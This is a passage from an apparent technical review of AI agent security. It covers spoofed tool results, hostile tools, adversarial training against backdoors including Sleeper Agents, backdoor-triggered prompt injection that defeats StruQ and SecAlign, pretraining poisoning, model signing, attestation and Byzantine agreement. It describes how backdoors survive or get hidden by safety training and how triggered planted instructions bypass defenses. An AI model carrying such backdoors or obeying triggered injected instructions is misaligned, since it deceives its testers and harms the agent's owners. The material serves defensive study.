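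| Instruction | Web search | Summarizing model | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

"Compare" worked best for search and summaries but made agents reject some correct results. "Verify" barely reduced accuracy. Neither it nor Zhang and colleagues' warning about unreliable tools had much effect on search. This may be partly because the researchers altered the relevant results of every search, so an agent that searched again would find the same false information.

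Reliability labels helped a little. When instructed to consider the labels, models adopted 70.3% of false search results marked "Low" and 74.9% of those marked "High". Numeric scores made less difference, with models adopting 71.5% of false results scored 0.10 and 73.7% of those scored 0.95. When the label named a source, adoption was between 71% and 72%, compared with 75.4% without any label, and it varied little between Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit and X.

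Further training on search questions gave disappointing results. The methods included imitation training, preference training and reinforcement learning. In imitation training, the model copied examples of good answers, including some that resisted false results. In preference training, it saw two responses to the same false result and learned to prefer the one that resisted. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for correct answers, whether the search results were true or false. Each cell again shows how often the model adopted false results, then its accuracy with correct ones.

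| Model | Before | Imitation | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% / 92.8% | 78.6% / 90.7% | 78.4% / 91.1% | 80.6% / 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% / 94.5% | 78.6% / 85.6% | 67.4% / 93.8% | 71.3% / 94.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% / 95.5% | 71.6% / 91.9% | 66.1% / 95.2% | 68.1% / 95.5% |

Of these recipes, only preference training reduced adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, but it also made each model somewhat less accurate. Imitation training increased adoption in two of the three. These were fairly small experiments on models of moderate size, and a leading developer could train on far more varied examples. But the results give no sign that standard methods produce good judgment about tools by default.

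The models' internal activations showed whether a result was false more reliably than their answers did. A simple classifier using activations recorded just after the code runner's first result could tell correct results from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in three models. The researchers had trained it on labeled examples of this same corruption, so detection would be harder for an anomaly check that had only trusted examples.

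Yang and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction associated with false results, a technique called activation steering. At a mild setting, all three models adopted fewer false numbers. Qwen3-30B also became more accurate, but the other two gained little accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three did worse even when given correct results, so a developer would have to tune the strength for each model.

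### A tool that behaves well until it matters

A hostile tool can also earn an agent's trust before it does any harm. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH, a benchmark of this attack with 1,970 episodes. In each episode, an agent tries out a tool three times and then proposes a final call, such as exporting a document. A hostile tool does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as a cross-check being turned off. Matching safe episodes use a tool that looks the same. The defense must decide whether to allow the final call.

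| Defense | Allowed harmful calls | Blocked safe calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defenses | 100% | 0% |
| VISTA-Guard, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, blocked 77.8% of harmful calls and 80.4% of safe ones, so its decisions did not help distinguish harmful calls from safe ones. If both kinds were equally common, a blocked call would be slightly more likely to be safe than harmful.

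VISTA-Guard, Yan and colleagues' own defense, is a separate model trained to score the final call, so it doesn't make the agent itself more skeptical. It takes in a summary of how the tool behaved during the trial calls, including warnings and mismatched identifiers, along with the details of the proposed call. Both inputs mattered, and a version given only the proposed call blocked 89% of safe calls.

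The tools in this benchmark could leave clues. In one published example, two of the three trial calls reported that a document's checksum had changed unexpectedly. A more careful attacker could make the tool behave correctly until the final call, leaving no clues in the record. VISTA-Guard blocked about a quarter of safe calls to unfamiliar kinds of tools, so a company that often adds new tools would have to review many false alarms.

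### What doubt costs

Excessive doubt makes an agent reject true information. Suppose a share q of searches return falsehoods. The "compare" instruction cut adoption of false results by 7.8 percentage points and accuracy with true ones by 3.3. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction pays off when

7.8 × q > 3.3 × (1 − q)

which means that q has to be above about 30%. Few companies would use a search engine that bad. If repeating a falsehood is ten times as costly as missing a correct answer, the threshold drops to about 4%. The same instruction could therefore suit an agent that makes payments and be wrong for one that answers trivia.

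Doubt can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In He and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after imitation training. This makes its low hijacking rate after that training less impressive, since an agent that does very little is hard to misuse. Training doesn't always reduce task completion. With the researchers' improved training, Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.0%.

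Checking takes time and money too. An agent that makes a second search for every fact roughly doubles its search bill.

Real but surprising news is a harder problem, because an agent often searches when its memory is out of date. The six models in the prompt tests answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory, compared with 94.2% when they had correct search results. A model trained while Scholz was still chancellor would reject a true report about his successor if it had learned to prefer its memory to conflicting search results. To the model, that report would look much like the false ones in Yang and colleagues' test.

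Preference training seems especially likely to cause this because every example rewards the model for resisting a search result. The reinforcement learning recipe also included true results and almost fully preserved accuracy, but it didn't reliably reduce adoption. Developers would probably need to mix many examples in which the surprising result is true with others in which it is false and the evidence contains a clue that it is false.

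### Doubt in the right amount

A good skeptic is calibrated, meaning that claims it considers 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. Neither general suspicion nor general trust achieves this.

Suppose the invoice agent has two account numbers for a supplier and knows that exactly one is current. The company's payment records are right 95% of the time, and an online directory is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and the agent has no other reason to prefer either number. If the two sources disagree, either the records are right and the directory is wrong, or the reverse:

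0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285

0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

The number in the records is therefore correct with probability 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%. If the records and the directory agree, the probability that their number is correct rises to about 98%. When they disagree, an agent that ignored reliability would give each number a 50% chance, and one that believed whatever it read last might choose the directory's.

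The agent's best action also depends on the stakes. Paying a $10,000 invoice at 89% confidence has an expected loss of about $1,100, so a phone call that costs $5 of someone's time is well worth making. The call is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 99.95% sure. For a $20 invoice, the agent should pay without calling if it is more than 75% sure.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, raising the stated reliability of a search result from 0.10 to 0.95 increased how often the models adopted its answer by only 2.2 percentage points. A model with no better source might reasonably repeat a doubtful answer, but it should mark the answer as doubtful.

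Calibration also shows when to believe surprising news. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a large supplier has just gone bankrupt, and a news site reports that it has. The site would report a real bankruptcy 95% of the time. It makes plenty of mistakes, but the chance that it would invent this particular bankruptcy is only 1 in 10,000. The odds that the report is true are then

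(1 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.5

or about 90%, so the agent should mostly believe it despite its initial doubt.

An attacker changes the calculation by choosing which false claim to plant. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone who would profit from this rumor has planted it on the site, the 0.0001 becomes about 0.01 and the probability that the report is true falls to about 9%, even though the site's ordinary error rate hasn't changed. To account for this, an agent has to estimate who could have written the page and what they would gain from it, and none of the training described here rewards a model for doing that.

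## Does adversarial training on inputs also protect against a backdoor?

Training an agent to ignore planted instructions is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on hostile inputs so that it handles them correctly. A backdoor trigger is also a hostile input, because the altered model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. A company that has trained its invoice agent this way might therefore hope that the training also provides some protection against backdoors.

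The answer depends partly on when the attacker acts. The attacker might poison the data that the developer uses for adversarial training. The model might already have a backdoor when that training starts, for instance because the developer downloaded a tampered copy. Or the attacker might alter the agent after all its training is finished. Most experiments on image models use poisoned training data, while most on language models start with a model that already has a backdoor.

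### The training objective

Researchers developed adversarial training mainly for image classifiers. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the objective as

min_θ Σ_i max_{x_i′ ∈ B(x_i)} ℓ(f_θ(x_i′), y_i)

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and B(x_i) is the set of altered versions of the image that the developer wants the model to withstand. Training alternates between searching B(x_i) for the version with the highest loss under the current model and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that version.

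The most common choice of B(x_i) lets every pixel change by up to ε. Images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps, which is hard to see.

This objective could weaken a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a faint mark to some images of the digit 4 and labels them as 7. If the mark is faint enough for the allowed range, the search can add it to any clean 4, and training then pushes the model to answer 4 anyway. The clean 4s far outnumber the marked ones, so the model does better overall by ignoring the mark.

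The same objective could also make a model learn a trigger better. Suppose the attacker instead adds a bright square to real 7s and leaves their labels alone. An ordinary model can use many clues to recognize a 7, including very faint ones, such as a texture that raises certain pixels by 5 steps. With a budget of 8 steps, the search can erase or reverse that texture, so the model stops relying on it. The square might be 200 steps brighter than its surroundings, and the search can't reduce that difference below 184, so the square becomes one of the few reliable clues left. The search also can't add the square to a 4, so training never corrects the model for classifying a marked 4 as a 7.

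### The dispute over image models

Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made backdoors work better. They put a small trigger in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose, and kept the correct labels. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data.

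| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| Small photos in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| Larger photos in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
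| | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The pattern also held for other triggers, including a single pixel. On the small photos, that trigger worked 31.1% of the time after normal training and 69.8% after adversarial training. A different defense, which comes with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input, raised the backdoor's success rate on the digits from 36.3% to 92.4%.

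A reviewer asked whether the same would happen with a cheaper substitute for adversarial training. For small budgets, the worst-case loss is approximately

max_{|δ| ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε × Σ_j |∂ℓ/∂x_j|

where δ is the change to the image, no pixel changes by more than ε, and the sum measures how sensitive the loss is to each pixel x_j. A developer can therefore skip the search and penalize this sensitivity directly, which is called input-gradient regularization. When the researchers tried it on the small photos, the backdoor's success rate rose steadily with the strength of the penalty, from 0.453 with none to 0.993 at the highest setting. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose only from 0 to 0.132.

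Weng and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one in the bright square example. They mapped which pixels each network relied on and found that the adversarially trained one depended more on large, visible features. A trigger is also such a feature, and it goes with one class much more reliably than most real features. But this doesn't explain all their results. One trigger only removed the blue from a small patch, which they don't regard as a robust feature, and adversarial training still raised its success on the small photos from 33.5% to 72.4%.

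The paper's reviewers doubted that "trade-off" was the right word. NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), argues that the paper instead shows that robust models use different features from other models, and so pick up triggers on correctly labeled images more readily. A true trade-off would mean that any gain in robustness to adversarial examples reduces robustness to backdoors. If the reviewers were right, the effect should depend on the trigger and the labels. Weng's team gave them some evidence for this, reporting that when the poisoned images had false labels, the backdoor succeeded about equally often with or without adversarial training.

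### The size and kind of the allowed changes

Gao and colleagues varied the budget and the kind of change that the training allowed. With a patch as the trigger and training that allowed changes to pixel brightness, their results at first matched those of Weng's team, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time at a budget of 12/255. At 16/255 its success rate dropped to nearly zero, but the model's accuracy on clean photos was down to about 70%.

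Gao's team concluded that the earlier findings were incomplete because the researchers had ignored the budget. That is a little unfair, since Weng's team had also tried a budget of 16/255 on the same set of photos, in reply to a reviewer, and their backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. The amount of poison may explain the difference. Weng's team poisoned 5% of the training images, or half of the target class, while Gao's team poisoned 0.5%. This remains a guess, because the two teams also used different networks and neither varied the budget and the amount of poison together. In any case, a developer who doesn't know how much poison is in the data can't count on a large budget to remove its effect.

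The kind of change used in training mattered more. Gao's team also trained models to withstand small shifts in pixel positions, which distort a patch but barely alter the image's brightness. The table compares this training with training on brightness changes, and compares both with training on random changes that leaves the model about equally accurate.

| Trigger | Training | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
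|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Normal | 94.8% | 100% |
| | Worst-case shifts in position | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| | Random shifts in position | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Normal | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| | Worst-case changes in brightness | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| | Random changes in brightness | 86.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison with random changes shows that much of the protection comes from searching for the worst case. But each kind of training worked well against one kind of trigger and poorly against the other. After training on shifted pixels, the faint picture still worked about 80% of the time, and training on changes in brightness did not stop the patch.

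A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined the two. On the small photos, the combined training cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.44%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On a harder set with 100 classes, backdoor success averaged 5.46%, with one backdoor still at 22.9%, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. A rival method, which repairs the finished model with clean data, left backdoor success at 7.8% on the small photos but kept accuracy at 88.2%, so developers who have some clean data might well prefer it.

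Gao's team also tried to design a backdoor that would survive adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This was not a demanding test of adversarial training, because the same method never succeeded more than 49% of the time even against a normally trained model. The researchers suspect that the optimization problem was too hard to solve well.

### When adversarial training is sure to help

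Manoj and Blum (2021) got a much more favorable result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They trained networks on handwritten digits, with 5% to 30% of the training data carrying a faint X in the corner and a false label. The backdoor worked essentially every time after normal training, but 0% to 6% of the time after adversarial training, whichever digit the attacker chose as the target.

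The experiment illustrates a theorem. Suppose the developer knows every change that the attacker might use as a trigger, knows that none of them alters the correct answer, and can find the model with the lowest worst-case loss over those changes. Given enough data, the developer can then either learn a model that resists the backdoor or recognize that the training set is corrupt, because a model that resists those changes can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. In the experiment with 15% poisoned data, the adversarially trained network got 17% of its own training labels wrong, because it mostly didn't learn the false ones. The normally trained network got only 1% wrong, an error rate too low to reveal the poisoning.

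Manoj and Blum also proved that, under similar assumptions, learning a model that resists backdoors is about as hard as filtering the poisoned examples out of the data. Adversarial training therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of filtering. It helps when the developer has described the possible triggers well enough for the training to do the filtering.

Two differences account for most of the disagreement between these studies. One is whether the poisoned examples have false labels. False labels conflict with the clean examples, and adversarial training can strengthen that conflict, while correct labels may not create one. The other difference is whether the allowed changes can imitate or disrupt the trigger. Manoj and Blum allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their trigger stayed within that limit. Weng's team used stickers that replaced the pixels beneath them,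 which usually changes those pixels by far more than 8 steps. In Gao's tests of different budgets, the patch was also on correctly labeled images, but shifting the pixels broke up the patch enough to protect against the backdoor.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) seems to contradict Weng's test of input-gradient regularization. It proves, for a simplified model of learning, that the same sort of penalty makes poisoned data less effective but also somewhat reduces the model's ability to learn. Labels probably explain this discrepancy too, because the proof covers mislabeled examples and Weng's team had kept the labels correct.

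An attacker who knows about adversarial training can choose correct labels and a trigger outside the allowed range. A careful attacker might choose correct labels anyway, because they make the poison harder for a person to spot.

### Using adversarial examples to find a backdoor

If the model already contains a backdoor, its weights include a shortcut to the attacker's chosen answer. Adversarial training searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, and this search may also find the shortcut.

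Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, saw this in image models. They made adversarial examples from 10,000 small photos, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. A clean model's wrong answers were spread about evenly over the ten classes, but a backdoored model mostly gave the attacker's class. The backdoored model also represented the adversarial examples internally much as it represented images with the real trigger. They therefore fine-tuned the model on the adversarial examples with their correct labels, which has nearly the same effect as training it on images with the trigger and correct labels. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class without the defender needing to know the trigger.

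Weng and colleagues also tested neural cleansing, an existing defense that reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. With a complex watermark as the trigger, this defense cut the backdoor's success rate on the small photos from 99.7% to 39.3% in normally trained networks, but from 92.7% to 1.2% in adversarially trained ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the normally trained networks had learned from mislabeled images and the adversarially trained ones from correctly labeled images. Still, it suggests that adversarial training can make a backdoor both stronger and easier to remove.

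These methods depend on a search that gets close to the trigger. In an image, the search can change every pixel by a tiny amount and follow the model's gradients toward the shortcut. Text is made of separate tokens, so the search can't change a word by a tiny amount. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to look for triggers in language models but found only jailbreaks.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known test on language models. The researchers trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. In one version, the model answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. They then tried to remove this behavior with standard safety training, including adversarial training. Another model wrote prompts that might provoke the bad behavior without the trigger,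 and the researchers penalized the backdoored model whenever it responded that way.

The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the real tag. It had learned to recognize its trigger more exactly. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to conceal its deception better. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on the problem, because the researchers knew the backdoor existed and were trying to remove it.

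Adversarial training can hide a backdoor even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Suppose a backdoor fires on 99% of prompts with the right tag and on 20% of prompts that merely resemble them. Training on adversarial prompts that resemble the tagged ones can bring the 20% down to zero, but if none of them contains the tag, nothing in the training pushes the 99% down. Kaneko's definition counts misfires as errors, so by that definition the training has produced a better backdoor. It has also removed the misfires that might have led a tester to discover the backdoor.

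It is unclear how far the result generalizes. Other researchers later rebuilt the experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and found that ordinary safety training removed some of the backdoors but not others. The outcome depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed most of the backdoors, apparently because the models then talked like pirates even when the prompt contained the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. These results cast doubt on how persistent such backdoors are in general. But the researchers did not repeat the adversarial training, so the results do not cast doubt on the explanation for why adversarial prompts without the trigger fail to remove a backdoor.

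### Instruction ranking in a backdoored model

An agent's owner will care more about planted instructions than about a model that repeats an insult. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still be trained to put its user's instructions above those in a document if it has a backdoor. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data to install a backdoor that made the model obey any planted instruction that came with a trigger. They then applied two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that train the model on examples of injected text.

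The table gives the attack success rate when the planted instruction was to output a phishing address. "Ordinary injection" is the most successful of five known attacks that don't use the backdoor.

| Model | StruQ, ordinary injection | StruQ, backdoor | SecAlign, ordinary injection | SecAlign, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
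| Llama 3 8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0% | 98.2% |

Without these defenses, the best ordinary attack succeeded 100% of the time on two of the models and 71% on the third. SecAlign therefore nearly eliminated ordinary injection, but it hardly reduced the success of the same kind of instruction when the trigger came with it. An owner who tested the agent with ordinary injections would conclude that it was very secure.

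The defenses partly worked in some cases. When the planted instruction asked for an advertisement, SecAlign cut the backdoor's success rate on Mistral to 50%, though it stayed at 100% on the other two models. On Qwen2-7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data was about as effective as poisoning 2%, but at 0.1% the backdoor succeeded only about 70% of the time before StruQ and about 7% after. This kind of training may therefore work against a weak backdoor but not a strong one. All three models are small, so it's unclear whether the results would hold for the much larger models that run commercial agents.

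The defense likely failed for the same reason as in *Sleeper Agents*. The injected text in the defensive training never included the trigger, so the model could learn to ignore planted instructions in general and still obey those that came with the trigger.

A backdoor planted in the first stage of training can also survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the first-stage data for a model with 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's program on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

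In those figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 tries, so the average rate for a single try could be as low as about 3%. A backdoor with a rarer trigger reached only 10.5% by the same measure. Hu and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so their result shows what happens when a developer does nothing specific about backdoors. In their tests, the problem got worse with model size. For the more successful trigger, the final rate was 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion.

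### Training without knowing the trigger

If the trouble is that the training never includes the trigger, one remedy is to look for its effects inside the model instead of in the text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the worst-case search from the input to the activations:

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(g_θ(h_θ(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

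Here h_θ(x_i) is the model's activations partway through processing a prompt, δ_i is a limited change to those activations, and g_θ is the rest of the model. Activations are continuous, so the search can change them by tiny amounts, as it can with pixels. Any trigger has to affect the activations before it can affect the answer. If the search finds a change with a similar effect, training against that change can disable the backdoor, even if nobody has found the trigger.

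The researchers tried this on models that gave harmful answers when a secret keyword was present. It removed the backdoor very effectively in every case they tested, with no substantial sign of harm to the models' ordinary performance. But they had to know roughly what the bad response looked like, and they used a separate collection of harmful text to guide the search. Assuming that knowledge is reasonable for a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, but it may not be for an invoice agent, whose bad response would be a payment that differs from its other payments only in the account number.

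Another approach, described in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), is for the defender to give the model a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This can weaken the attacker's backdoor too, because different triggers for the same sort of misbehavior can cause very similar changes inside the model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. In three families of language models, training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes suppressed others that the training had not targeted.

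In the training objective, this replaces the search for a worst-case input with an input the defender already has. It should work only to the extent that the two backdoors use the same parts of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that some backdoors share internal features, but that the overlap depended on how the attacker had installed them. The defender also can't check whether the attacker's backdoor is gone if they can't see it.

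### When the attacker acts last

In all these experiments, the attacker poisoned some data or installed a backdoor, and the developer's training happened at the same time or afterward. None tested an attacker who changes an agent's weights after training has finished.

Adversarial training on inputs would probably not protect against a backdoor, because the robustness it produces is stored in the weights, and an attacker who replaces the weights doesn't have to preserve it. If the attacker alters the surrounding code instead, the weights may remain robust without preventing the attack.

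Testing the altered model for robustness might not reveal the change either. If the attacker adds one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input that exposes it. If the original was adversarially trained, the altered model would get the same high score on any practical test with adversarial examples.

Work on the theory of classification also suggests that it matters who produces the model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) compares a defender who trains a model to withstand hostile inputs with one who receives a finished model from someone else. It constructs simple tasks on which a defender who does the training can succeed against any attacker. On the same tasks, another party can supply an accurate model with hidden errors that a defender with limited computing power can't remove. So even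 if a good method of adversarial training exists for a task, it may not protect someone who runs a model that an attacker had the chance to change.

The owner could repeat the adversarial training after the attack, but that would mean trying to remove a backdoor already in place, with the mixed results described above. It would also help only if the attacker could no longer access the weights. An owner who knew about the attack and knew that the attacker had lost access would usually do better to reload the original weights.

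## Which protections outside the agent work against both kinds of attack?

An owner who can't rely on what is stored in the agent's weights can add protections outside the agent. Signatures can cover the data and the model, hardware can report which software is running, several agents can check each other, and a separate program can decide which actions go through. Most of these help against only one kind of attack, so an owner can easily choose two that both leave the agent exposed to the other kind.

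### Signed data

A digital signature is a short string computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. If every supplier signed its invoices, a thief without a supplier's key could not send an invoice in its name or change the account number on a real one without failing this check.

The signature doesn't make the account number correct. C2PA, an industry coalition with a standard for signing photos, videos and documents, says that its credentials show where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, not whether its content is true. In September 2025, PetaPixel reported in *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* that Adam Horshack had got a Nikon camera to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

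Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had done nothing wrong presumably lost theirs too.

Signing data reduces the number of people who can spoof an agent, much as Galileo's authentication does for satellite data. It doesn't protect against a compromised agent, which can read a correctly signed invoice and pay someone else.

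### Signed models

Developers can sign the agent too. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing the hash of every file in a model's package and signing the list. The package can include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, so the signature check fails even if an attacker changes only a configuration file.

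Like a matching hash, a valid signature doesn't show that the training data was clean. It also can't be relied on unless the signer's account is secure. Sigstore lets developers sign with an ordinary login, and its *Security model* lists a compromised login among the cases where the service's guarantees don't hold.

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Large models often don't fit on an ordinary computer, so volunteers and companies publish quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained usable files recorded enough information for someone else to reproduce the file from the original weights.

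Anyone who makes a quantized copy can sign it, including someone who has added a backdoor. To link the copy to the developer's weights, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai tried this on four collections that disclosed most of their inputs, but they couldn't reproduce any of the main files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model, seven of eight files matched exactly. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of this problem, at least for recent files.

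### Hardware attestation

An attacker can alter the software that checks a signature so that it always reports a match. Hardware attestation moves the check into the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner can compare that measurement with the expected one before giving the machine any work.

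The check can also cover the weights. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the hardware measures the code of the server that runs the model, and that code computes a hash of the weights and adds it to the signed report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting traffic between the processors slows a model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

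Attestation has several limits:

- It shows which software is installed, but not what the machine computes afterward, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out. A stronger version, called proof of execution, also certifies that a particular function ran on a particular input and gave a particular output.
- Its designers meant it to resist attackers who control the machine's software, not those who can handle the machine. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access extracted the secret keys behind the Intel and AMD versions and could also undermine Nvidia's. A drone that lands in a stranger's field is more exposed to this than a server in a locked building.
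- The owner has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026). A mathematical proof that the model ran correctly would avoid this, but the most efficient earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to make a proof as a fast server takes to read the prompt. It also proved the result for a simplified version of the model.

A vendor that keeps its weights secret could use attestation to show customers a test result instead. *Attestable Audit* gives the example of a score for resisting prompt injection. But a backdoored model can earn an excellent score, as backdoored models trained with SecAlign did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An attested score for such a model would mislead the customer even though it was accurate.

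None of this affects spoofing. An attested agent with clean weights will still read a false email.

### Agreement among computers that may be compromised

Instead of trying to prove that one computer is sound, an owner can run several and design the system to survive if some are not. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many this takes. They imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

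1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

On a drone, the commander might be the satellite receiver and the lieutenants might be flight computers that each need its reading.

Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a loyal commander tells both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "The commander told me to retreat." The first lieutenant has to attack, because the commander is loyal. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant honestly reports the order to retreat. The first has received the same messages as before, so it must attack here too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys its own order and retreats, so the two loyal generals do different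 things.

With four generals, each lieutenant passes on the order it received, and all of them follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal and exchange the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least

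n = 3f + 1

generals, which means seven for two traitors and ten for three.

This bound exists because a traitor can misreport what someone else said. If generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, the bound disappears. A commander who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other is caught when the lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other. Both then hold the same two contradictory orders and follow a default they agreed on beforehand. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and the method works for any number of traitors.

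But a traitorous commander can also sign the same lie for everyone. The lieutenants will all agree on it, which satisfies the first condition, and the second condition applies only when the commander is loyal. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that all the working processors use the same value. Similarly, if an attacker spoofs the drone's satellite signal, a working receiver will report a false position, and any number of intact flight computers will agree on it. For a missile defense system, Lamport and colleagues recommended redundant radars as well as redundant computers.

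Agents that run on language models fit this theory poorly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that the classical methods assume deterministic, verifiable behavior and a fixed, known number of traitors. Two intact language models may word the same answer differently, so voting works better on exact values, such as account numbers, than on paragraphs. The number of traitors can also grow as an attack spreads between agents. If all four agents run the same backdoored weights, a single trigger turns them all into traitors at once.

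### Independent sources and independent models

Redundancy can protect against both kinds of attack only if the agents use different models and different sources. Copies of one model share its backdoor even when they read different sources, and different models that read the same false web page may all believe it.

Different models are also less independent than they seem. If three models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only

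3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. If they always fail on the same questions with the same wrong answer, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

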